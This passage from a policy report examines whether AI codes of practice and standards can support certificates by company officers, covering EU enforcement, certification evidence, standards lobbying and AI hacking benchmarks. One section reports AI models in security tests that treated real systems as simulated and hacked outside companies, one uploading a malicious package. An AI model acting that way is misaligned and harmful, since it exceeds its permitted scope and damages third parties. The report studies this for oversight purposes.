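The Code has this legal effect because the EU's institutions assessed it. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also found it adequate. Both assessed the Code's text, not any company's conduct, so an officer cannot cite the opinion as evidence that their company's safeguards are good enough.

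Until July 2026, the Commission could also give a code "general validity" by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision that puts EU law into effect. It was never clear what this would mean. On one reading, the Code would have become the only accepted way of demonstrating compliance, even for companies that hadn't signed it. The European Union deleted the power, reasoning that codes have such "limited legal effect" that formal approval is not strictly necessary.

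The amended Act still refers to an "approved" code in places. The sensible reading is that this now means a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. Recital 41 supports this reading, since it says that providers should be able to rely on such codes.

A harmonised standard could give these models a presumption of conformity, and the Act lets companies rely on codes only until one is published. The Commission left these models out of its main request for standards and does not appear to have made a separate one for them since. In August 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reported that no harmonised standard for these models existed.

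### Companies that signed, and companies that didn't

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Commission says the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Some of the 21 probably have no such model, so their signatures are not evidence of how they manage systemic risk.

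xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission accepted this, and said that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance with the rules on transparency and copyright in some other way. The AI Act expressly allows for a different kind of partial signing, in which companies without systemic-risk models limit themselves to the duties in Article 53. Having accepted xAI's choice, the Commission would find it awkward to object if another frontier developer signed the other two chapters and left out this one. A certificate should therefore name the chapter.

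Companies that don't sign the code have the same legal duties as those that do. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattacks. But they have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and so must explain and defend their own methods. They may also receive more requests for information than signatories do. The Commission has said that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they are keeping their commitments.

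A sensible non-signatory would probably go through the chapter measure by measure and explain what it does instead. That comparison could also support a certificate, because whether a company ran a test or reported an incident within five days is a question of fact, regardless of whether it signed the Code. A national law could require every frontier developer, including those that refused to sign, to certify against named parts of the chapter.

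### Enforcement since August 2026

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative".

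By August, the AI Office expected companies to have worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose and whether they carried systemic risk. It also expected them to have prepared documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

Companies would be unwise to treat the AI Office's letters as optional, even though the Office called each one a "Simple request for information". It probably sent them under Article 91, in which case companies have to answer and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

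These requests suggest that the AI Office starts by checking what a company says about itself. It can compare the answers with documents that the company has produced under the Code:

- **The framework**, which contains the risk tiers and describes who is responsible for what.
- **The Model Report**, which includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
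- **The latest framework assessment**, in which the company must list any occasions when it failed to follow its own framework, with the reasons. An officer should read this list before signing anything.

Contradictions between these documents would be easy to find, but a mistake repeated in all of them would be harder to catch. If Halden gave the January test results in its Model Report without mentioning the version, and repeated them in its answers, the paperwork would look consistent.

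The AI Office has other ways to discover such a mistake. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on these models. The engineer who warned Amadi that the tests were out of date could send the same warning to the AI Office. If documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself and to request access to it, including its source code. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support these evaluations. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

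The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the Code, about safety incidents. Incidents are a better test of adherence than a general questionnaire, because the Code requires companies to record what happened, what part the model played and which safeguards failed. The AI Office can compare the date staff realised a model was involved with the date of the report. It can also check whether the company reconsidered its justification for releasing the model, since the Code lists a serious incident or a near miss among the reasons for updating the Model Report.

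Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, so an officer should state which models a certificate covers.

### A statement about one release

If Halden had tested the right version of Tern, its chief risk officer could sign this:

> "Halden has signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. Before releasing Tern on 15 March 2027, Halden tested the release version for each of the four systemic risks named in the chapter. Schedule 1 gives the date and result of every test and names the independent evaluators who took part. Tern did not exceed the limits in Schedule 2, which Halden set for itself. Halden gave the AI Office its Model Report on 12 March 2027. Schedule 3 lists every departure from the chapter that Halden has identified in connection with this release. This statement does not certify that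 Halden complied with Article 55 of the AI Act."

The AI Office could check most of this from documents it already holds. Others would struggle to check it, because the AI Office must keep Model Reports confidential and companies have to publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A legislature outside the EU that uses the Code as its benchmark should therefore require companies to submit the full Model Report, along with the certificate, to the regulator in its jurisdiction.

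## Does conformity show that a system is safe?

A company can meet every requirement in any of the three candidate documents and still release a dangerous system, because the documents mostly leave risk limits to the company. If Halden AI sets Tern's limit at 18 of 20 simulated network attacks completed, a version that completes 17 is within the limit.

People who write management-system standards accept that certification doesn't require any particular level of safety performance. Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on occupational health and safety, acknowledged this in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification body LRQA.

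Conformity can't guarantee safety, but it could still be useful evidence of safety if companies that follow a standard are safer on average than companies that don't. Researchers have tested this for workplace safety, where governments have counted injuries for decades.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 came into effect in 1999 and was the main international standard for managing health and safety at work until ISO 45001 succeeded it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it specified how organisations should manage risk but set no limit on harm.

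The best evidence on its effects comes from the United States. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification bodies' records with injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected between 1995 and 2016. Ten certification bodies supplied details of just over 1,300 certifications, according to LRQA, and private employers must by law answer the Bureau's survey. The comparison included roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. The number is probably this low because the survey covers only a sample of workplaces each year.

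Viswanathan and colleagues matched each certified site with a similar uncertified one and compared how injuries changed at both. They estimated that certification reduced all injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent. To see what the first figure means, suppose a certified factory goes from 50 injuries a year to 36, while its uncertified match goes from 50 to 45. Injuries at the certified factory would probably have fallen to 45 anyway, so the estimated effect of certification is the drop from 45 to 36, which is 20 per cent.

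They also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. LRQA reports that, in an earlier version of the study, each additional injury or illness reduced the odds that a site would adopt the standard within two years by 21 per cent. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified sites would therefore overstate the standard's effect. Matching sites and comparing trends removes much of this problem, but not all. If a new factory manager buys safer machines and applies for a certificate in the same year, the certificate will seem to have prevented injuries that the machines prevented. BSI, which sells certification, overstates the evidence when it calls the research conclusive proof.

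Results from Spain are less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. The table shows accidents per 1,000 employees.

| Firms and type of accident | Certified | Uncertified | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms, minor | 54.3 | 62.4 | No |
| All firms, serious | 0.80 | 1.27 | No |
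| All firms, fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Construction, minor | 104.6 | 185.6 | Yes |
| Construction, serious | 0.64 | 5.33 | Yes |

The researchers concluded that certification was "only loosely related" to better safety. After they accounted for a firm's sector and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, sector and size together explained less than 5 per cent of the variation between firms.

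Most of the gap in deaths comes from mining and manufacturing, and deaths are so rare that a few accidents could account for much of it. The survey also recorded each firm only once, so a company that sought certification because a worker had died would count as a certified company with a death. The data may also be unreliable. Interviewers got their information from managers and checked it against outside sources only where they could. A certification rate of 37 per cent seems very high for a sample in which more than a quarter of the firms had fewer than ten employees.

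Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification was more common in sectors with more accidents, which seems to contradict the American result. Both can be true, because construction firms have more reason than schools to get a certificate, but the safer construction firms may be the ones that manage to get it. The figures for construction fit this explanation, although the certified builders were also larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents.

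The results of other studies also conflict. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers, and more so where operations were complex and tightly linked. Among the smaller studies that Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues reviewed, one of 149 Spanish firms found fewer accidents after certification, while studies of four Colombian companies and six Iranian ones found no significant effect.

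A management-system standard probably prevents some ordinary workplace injuries. This is only modest support for ISO/IEC 42001, because the harms that most worry legislators are unusual and rare. According to Cottam, even the American researchers had only imprecise evidence about the most severe injuries. An employer also sees its injured workers and pays for their absence, whereas a frontier developer may never meet the people its model harms.

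Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001, which dates only from December 2023. Researchers would need a survey like the Bureau's, in which certified and uncertified companies must report the same kinds of incident, before and after certification. Until such a study exists, no officer can cite evidence that companies certified to the standard release safer AI.

### The breast implants that passed their audits

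The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certified quality system the whole time it was fraudulently making breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. The fraud affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

The certification body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. Criminal investigators later established that PIP had started using the unapproved gel in October 2002, the month of the first renewal, according to France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). TÜV Rheinland also approved the design of the implants in 2004 and again in May 2009. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and a court later convicted PIP's managers of aggravated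 deception and fraud.

PIP didn't follow its approved quality system, and its managers deceived the auditors. People often cite the case as proof that a company can follow a quality standard and still sell a dangerous product, but it shows instead that a company can hold a conformity certificate without following the standard.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the facts in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). In the French proceedings, however, the auditors told investigators that they had checked the purchasing department. Either way, they missed that in 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it.

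According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), TÜV Rheinland maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, never the implants. It also argued that comparing gel with implants was harder than it sounds, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel from many raw materials, separate the relevant implants from PIP's other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders.

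Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do under the medical-devices directive of the time. The court's answer had two parts:

- **In every case**, the body had to examine the design file, audit the quality system, visit the manufacturer's premises and carry out periodic inspections. It had no general duty to arrive unannounced, test devices or read business records.
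- **If there was evidence that a device might break the rules**, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. It could choose its methods, but it could not choose to do nothing.

The court also held that the notified body's involvement is meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law, according to its press release, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case involving breast implants* (2017).

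The French courts then had to decide what counts as evidence. In 2021 an appeal court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. Two years later, the Cour de cassation agreed that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. But it overturned part of the ruling because the appeal court had blamed TÜV Rheinland for certification from April 2001, before the fraud began, while also finding that auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. In two further 2024 rulings, French judges held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced or evidence-led inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

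An AI auditor could make a similar comparison. If Halden says it ran 500 cyberattack tests on the release version of Tern, its computing records should show them. If the records show no testing after the last round of training, they contradict Halden's claim, just as a record of 20,000 implants and no gel would. A law that relies on conformity certificates should require auditors to make such comparisons every time. The European court required extra checks only after a warning sign, and an auditor who never compares the records may never see one.

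### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases. Staff had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

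Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported the Meta incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code of Practice, and Meta did not. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Google has announced one that covers Gemini services. Meta does not appear to have announced one. It is unclear whether either certificate covers the company's internal security testing.

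The incidents confirm that neither signing the Code nor holding a certificate guarantees safe conduct. They provide little evidence about whether the Code or the standard reduces risk, because three companies are far too few to compare and nobody has published how many such tests each one ran. A company with better monitoring may also find and disclose more incidents than a careless one. An incident doesn't prove that a company broke the Code, which is written on the assumption that incidents will happen and sets deadlines for reporting them.

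It is more troubling for an officer that the safety work itself caused the harm. The statement "Our staff ran every cyberattack test on the list" could have been true while the tests were attacking strangers. A list that covers only what staff should find out about the model won't address this risk. It should also include a check that the test environment is isolated, which staff can complete and record before they start.

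### A standard with pass marks

China has taken a different approach with GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the basic security of generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard rather than a compulsory one. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. TC260-003 required the following checks:

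| What assessors check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures a service can have and still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 15 |

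An officer certifying against the national standard should take the figures from the 2025 text, not from its predecessor.

These pass marks stop the company from choosing how many failures to tolerate, which ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework both allow. If the service gives acceptable answers to 880 of 1,000 questions, it fails, however good the company's policies are. The last two checks also complement each other, because a service that refused everything would pass the third but fail the fourth.

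But passing is weaker evidence of safety than the percentages suggest. The provider can run the assessment itself and draws the questions from a bank it maintains, so easier questions improve its chance of passing. People also have to decide which answers are acceptable. The 31 risks in TC260-003 are mainly about content, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and political material that Chinese law prohibits, so a perfect score would not show whether Tern can attack a hospital network.

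The numbers are also unsuitable for rare, catastrophic failures. If a model gives useful help with a weapon once in every thousand attempts, testers would have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failure in 300 random attempts. Even if they saw 15, the model would pass. Allowing 15 failures would be absurd for instructions that could kill thousands of people, though it may be tolerable for insulting answers.

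A legislature can set pass marks without using these percentages. Pass marks work best for failures that are common enough to count, such as qualified applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects. Where one number won't suit every product, the JRC suggests that standards should require companies to show that their chosen measures and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". This requirement is weaker than a fixed pass mark but stronger than accepting whatever limit the company picks.

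### Why certify process at all?

Catastrophic risk is hard to measure, so a modest claim that an investigator can disprove may be more useful than an ambitious one that nobody can check. A dishonest officer could certify a low chance of catastrophe at little more personal risk than an honest one, but an officer who lies about which tests staff ran risks being contradicted by the test log.

Bisconti and Galisai defend standards on similar grounds. They acknowledge that a model can give different answers to the same question and that small changes in the test data can produce much worse results. They therefore want standards to require companies to report how much their results vary, give outsiders an environment for rerunning the tests, and commission adversarial testing from people independent of the developers. Where nobody knows the right threshold, a company could release the system in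 stages and watch for early signs of harm. Bisconti and Galisai concede that these requirements don't "solve AI safety in the abstract", but argue that they let people compare systems, notice when one gets worse and hold companies to their claims.

The PIP case suggests that records of what a company did can reveal a danger before anyone can measure the harm. TÜV Rheinland argued in court that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than competitors' between 2002 and 2007, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, anyone who judged PIP by its results would have seen nothing wrong for seven years, even though the purchase records contained the evidence by 2004.

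However, companies can become good at producing records. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that many firms adopted OHSAS 18001 mostly for show, and that the paperwork may have drawn attention away from improving safety. An AI company could do the same by certifying that it had run dozens of tests it knew its model would pass.

Process claims are therefore most informative when the process could have stopped the release. A regulator can ask which test result would have made the company hold the model back, and whether anyone wrote that down before the tests began. If Halden wrote that Tern must not complete more than 2 of 20 attacks, and a truthful certificate states that staff ran the tests and followed the rule, the public can infer that Tern stayed within that limit. If no result would have changed the decision, the public can infer only that staff ran the tests.

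## Checking who wrote the document

A benchmark document's drafters decide which tests it requires and which choices it leaves to companies. Some drafters work for companies that will have to follow it. The document may still be good, but legislators should find out who drafted it and who could overrule the drafters before giving it legal effect.

### Votes, comments and appointed chairs

ISO works through national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany. For ISO/IEC 42001, these bodies nominated experts to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The experts had to reach consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on an important point from any significant group. The national bodies then voted on the finished draft.

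CEN and CENELEC use a similar procedure for European standards. In the working groups of their joint committee, JTC 21, experts speak for themselves or their employers. The national bodies vote, and each has a "mirror committee" that agrees its country's position. The public can comment on a draft through their national body before the final vote. Four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests receive EU money to take part, but cannot vote.

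NIST's own staff wrote the NIST framework, published two drafts for comment and decided which comments to accept. Companies could try to persuade the staff but had no vote, nor did anyone else. The government has more direct influence. In 2025, the White House told NIST to remove certain subjects from the framework.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the EU Code of Practice. They published three drafts and invited about 1,000 participants to comment. The chairs did not need a vote or a consensus, so they could adopt a measure that most participants opposed.

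### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. The best-known count of members is in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few from other online sources.

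It found 143 people. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

The count is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the true number was 200, the share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 per cent, if none of the 57 missing people came from business, to 68 per cent, if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think the sample is biased, but consultants use LinkedIn to find clients, so they may be more likely than civil servants to mention their membership there.

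The Commission has given two different accounts of the balance. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or the categories may differ. A self-employed consultant with corporate clients could count as an independent in the questionnaire and as industry in the campaigners' list. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the results are on a platform that only participants can use.

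The national bodies hold the votes, so a majority on JTC 21 would not be enough to control a standard, but business is strong in the national bodies too. Two of the 89 people on BSI's AI committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 on the Dutch committee came from industry. A multinational can join committees in several countries where it has offices. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had all voiced similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager".

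Only a few members do much of the drafting. An officer on one national committee estimated that no more than five people actually write the standards. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and then became JTC 21's editor for quality management, which EN 18286 covers.

### The argument industry lost

The history of EN 18286 is also the best evidence that a large industry presence doesn't guarantee the result industry wants. An expert who sat on both committees recalled "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the EU's quality management standard, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable. JTC 21 went through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and departed from it where the AI Act required something different.

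Other interest groups also took part in this work. Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded organisations, led the working group responsible for EN 18286. ANEC, which represents consumers, had experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, which has to cover its work on all standards, not only those for AI.

The European Commission argues that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Both points are true, and they justify having engineers from AI companies on the committee, but not hiding who employs those engineers.

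The Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard probably protected the EU here, because it meant that winning the argument inside the committee was not enough.

### Separate workshops for model providers

Companies that develop general-purpose models had much better access to the Code's chairs than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl, draws on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list.

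About 350 other organisations had to rely on working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves, and only a few received speaking slots. Civil society groups had their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

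Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, but this mattered little in meetings where most of the other stakeholders could not speak.

Another concern is the consultants the AI Office hired to support the process. According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Wavestone's business relationship with Microsoft doesn't prove that anyone distorted a summary, but participants had no easy way to check.

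There are good reasons for some of this unequal access. Only model providers can sign the Code, and only they carry the legal duties it covers. They also know best how their models work. The AI Act gives them a bigger role, since it lets them "participate" in drawing up a code while civil society and academics may "support the process". The European Commission accordingly described them as the Code's "main addressees".

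The chairs were also unpaid, and were free to meet anyone else who asked. But they needed companies to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and it didn't. A threat like this gives companies influence that no voting rule can remove. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) added in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

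### What changed between the drafts

A legislator can check some of these claims by comparing the drafts with the final text.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies had to assess | A risk "for potential consideration" | Not one of the four named risks. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, but they judge which are systemic. |
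| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the company's terms |

In lobbying papers for EU member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that the risk of discrimination should be optional, and it became optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies coordinated their positions, although both could have copied a trade association's text.

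The chairs may still have changed the draft because they found the argument convincing. The AI Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and even a small, old model can discriminate. Whatever the reason, readers of a certificate need to know about the change. If an officer at Halden AI truthfully certifies that staff assessed all four named risks, the public learns nothing about whether Tern treats people unfairly.

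The final Code's copyright text is stricter than the third draft's, so the companies lost some of their earlier gains. A participant interviewed by the campaigners said the companies also resisted outside evaluation, but the final Code requires it, with exceptions. Anyone who judged the Code by its third draft alone would have overestimated the companies' success.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The new rules would require the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants name their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

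The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards a year earlier. The Commission often has outside consultants assess finished standards, but it had decided to use its own staff for the AI standards.

The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every AI provider. That is a fair objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but requiring consultants to name their clients would not exclude anyone. The Commission also said that the only affiliation the committee's platform shows for each expert is the national body that appointed them. The officials who assess a standard therefore can't tell from the membership list which companies its authors work for.

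Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

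The European Ombudsman made no finding against the Commission, although the headline of its announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), could suggest one. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. They came six weeks after the Commission cited EN 18286, so they can only help with later standards and revisions.

### When conformity protects a person from prosecution

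If meeting a standard is only evidence of care, a court is free to give little weight to a standard that companies wrote to suit themselves. The court cannot do this if the law bars the prosecution of any officer whose company met the standard.

Suppose an early draft of a standard requires companies to run cyberattack tests on "the release version" of a model. A committee member who works as an engineer at Halden proposes "a representative version" instead, because repeating every test after each small change would waste weeks. The other members find this reasonable and agree. Halden then tests Tern in January, makes it much better at hacking, and releases it in March.

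If conformity is only evidence, a prosecutor can argue that the wording is too loose and point out that Halden proposed it. If conformity is a complete defence, the case against Ruth Amadi, Halden's chief executive, depends on whether the January version was "representative". Halden would then have helped to write its chief executive's defence, even if its engineer acted in good faith.

The same power can harm officers at other companies. Drafting often starts with an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that "those who already have a policy can set the frame". A large developer could get its own internal procedure adopted as a requirement, and an officer at a smaller rival might then be prosecuted for falsely certifying that their company met it.

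In either case, a court would want to know why the committee chose its words, but it might struggle to find out because JTC 21's minutes are not public. The Code's chairs signed declarations that prevent them from discussing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, calls for a system in which "no delegation of lawmaking takes place". Letting a private committee define who is immune from prosecution would be an extreme example of such delegation. A legislature that wants to offer immunity should write the conditions into the statute itself.

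### Paying to read the rules

The NIST framework and the Code of Practice are free, but standards bodies sell ISO/IEC 42001 and European standards and use the income to fund their work. A company can easily afford a copy, but an injured person or a whistleblower may not want to pay to find out whether a certificate is false.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Public.Resource.Org* in March 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

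The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was cited in October 2026, so anyone should now be able to request it. ISO/IEC 42001 has not been cited, and the judgment gives nobody a right to a free copy of it.

Drafts and minutes are harder to obtain. The Commission says it must refuse to release them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The court has not decided the point, as Anjinho noted in April 2026 in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

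A link to a document is also more useful than a right to request it. Any law that punishes an officer for a false claim about a standard should require the regulator to publish the relevant clauses, and the legislature should pay the standards body for permission if necessary.

### Questions for a legislator

A legislator can put these questions to whoever proposes a benchmark document:

1. Who wrote the text, who employed them, and which clients did the consultants have?
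2. Who could vote, and could one company influence the votes of several countries?
3. Which public body can refuse the document, and has it ever refused one?
4. What did the largest companies ask for, and how much of it is in the final text?
5. Which requirements made those companies change something they were already doing?
6. Can an officer, a prosecutor and an injured person all read the full text without paying?
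7. If a court has to interpret an unclear clause, can it obtain the drafts and minutes?

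## Keeping the benchmark up to date

Even a well-drafted benchmark can become outdated as the dangers of AI change. A legislature therefore has to decide who updates it and how an update affects certificates that officers have already signed.

### How old the documents are

| Document | Date of the current text | Age in December 2026 | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, version 1.0 | January 2023 | Almost four years | Revision under way. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028. |
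| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Three years | Within five years of publication, so by the end of 2028 |
| Code of Practice | July 2025 | About 17 months | The AI Act sets no interval. The AI Office encourages reviews "as appropriate". |
| EN 18286 | July 2026 | About five months | Within five years, so by 2031 |

When ISO reviews a standard, the national bodies vote to keep, revise or withdraw it, and a revision can easily take another two or three years. ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore stay as it is until 2030 or later even if every deadline is met.

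The year in a standard's name does not always show how old its text is. In March 2026 the European standards organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for voluntary use as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, without changing the text. The catalogue entry for the Dutch edition, Netherlands Standards' *NEN-EN-ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), lists it as identical to the 2023 version. An officer who certifies against "the 2026 standard" is therefore relying on a text from December 2023.

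Newer texts aren't necessarily stricter, either, since the White House told NIST to take subjects out of its framework.

NIST is also trying to speed up the writing of standards. In its "Zero Drafts" pilot, NIST staff write a thorough preliminary text and then hand it to a standards body (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation*, 2026). This should save the standards committee some time, but its members still have to reach agreement. The pilot's first draft, published in July 2026, covers public documentation, not model testing.

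### Eight months of progress in hacking

The AI Security Institute, a UK government research organisation, tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Its 2026 results give some idea of how much this ability can change between two meetings of a standards committee.

| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
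| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy: hardened, with no deliberate way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed it before April. The Institute warned then that it could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

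By December, the answer for newer models was yes, at least in a simulation. The Institute had spent five months building the simulated range, Zero Energy, with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model typically needed about 15 hours and $168 to break in. The Institute's chief executive said staff had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

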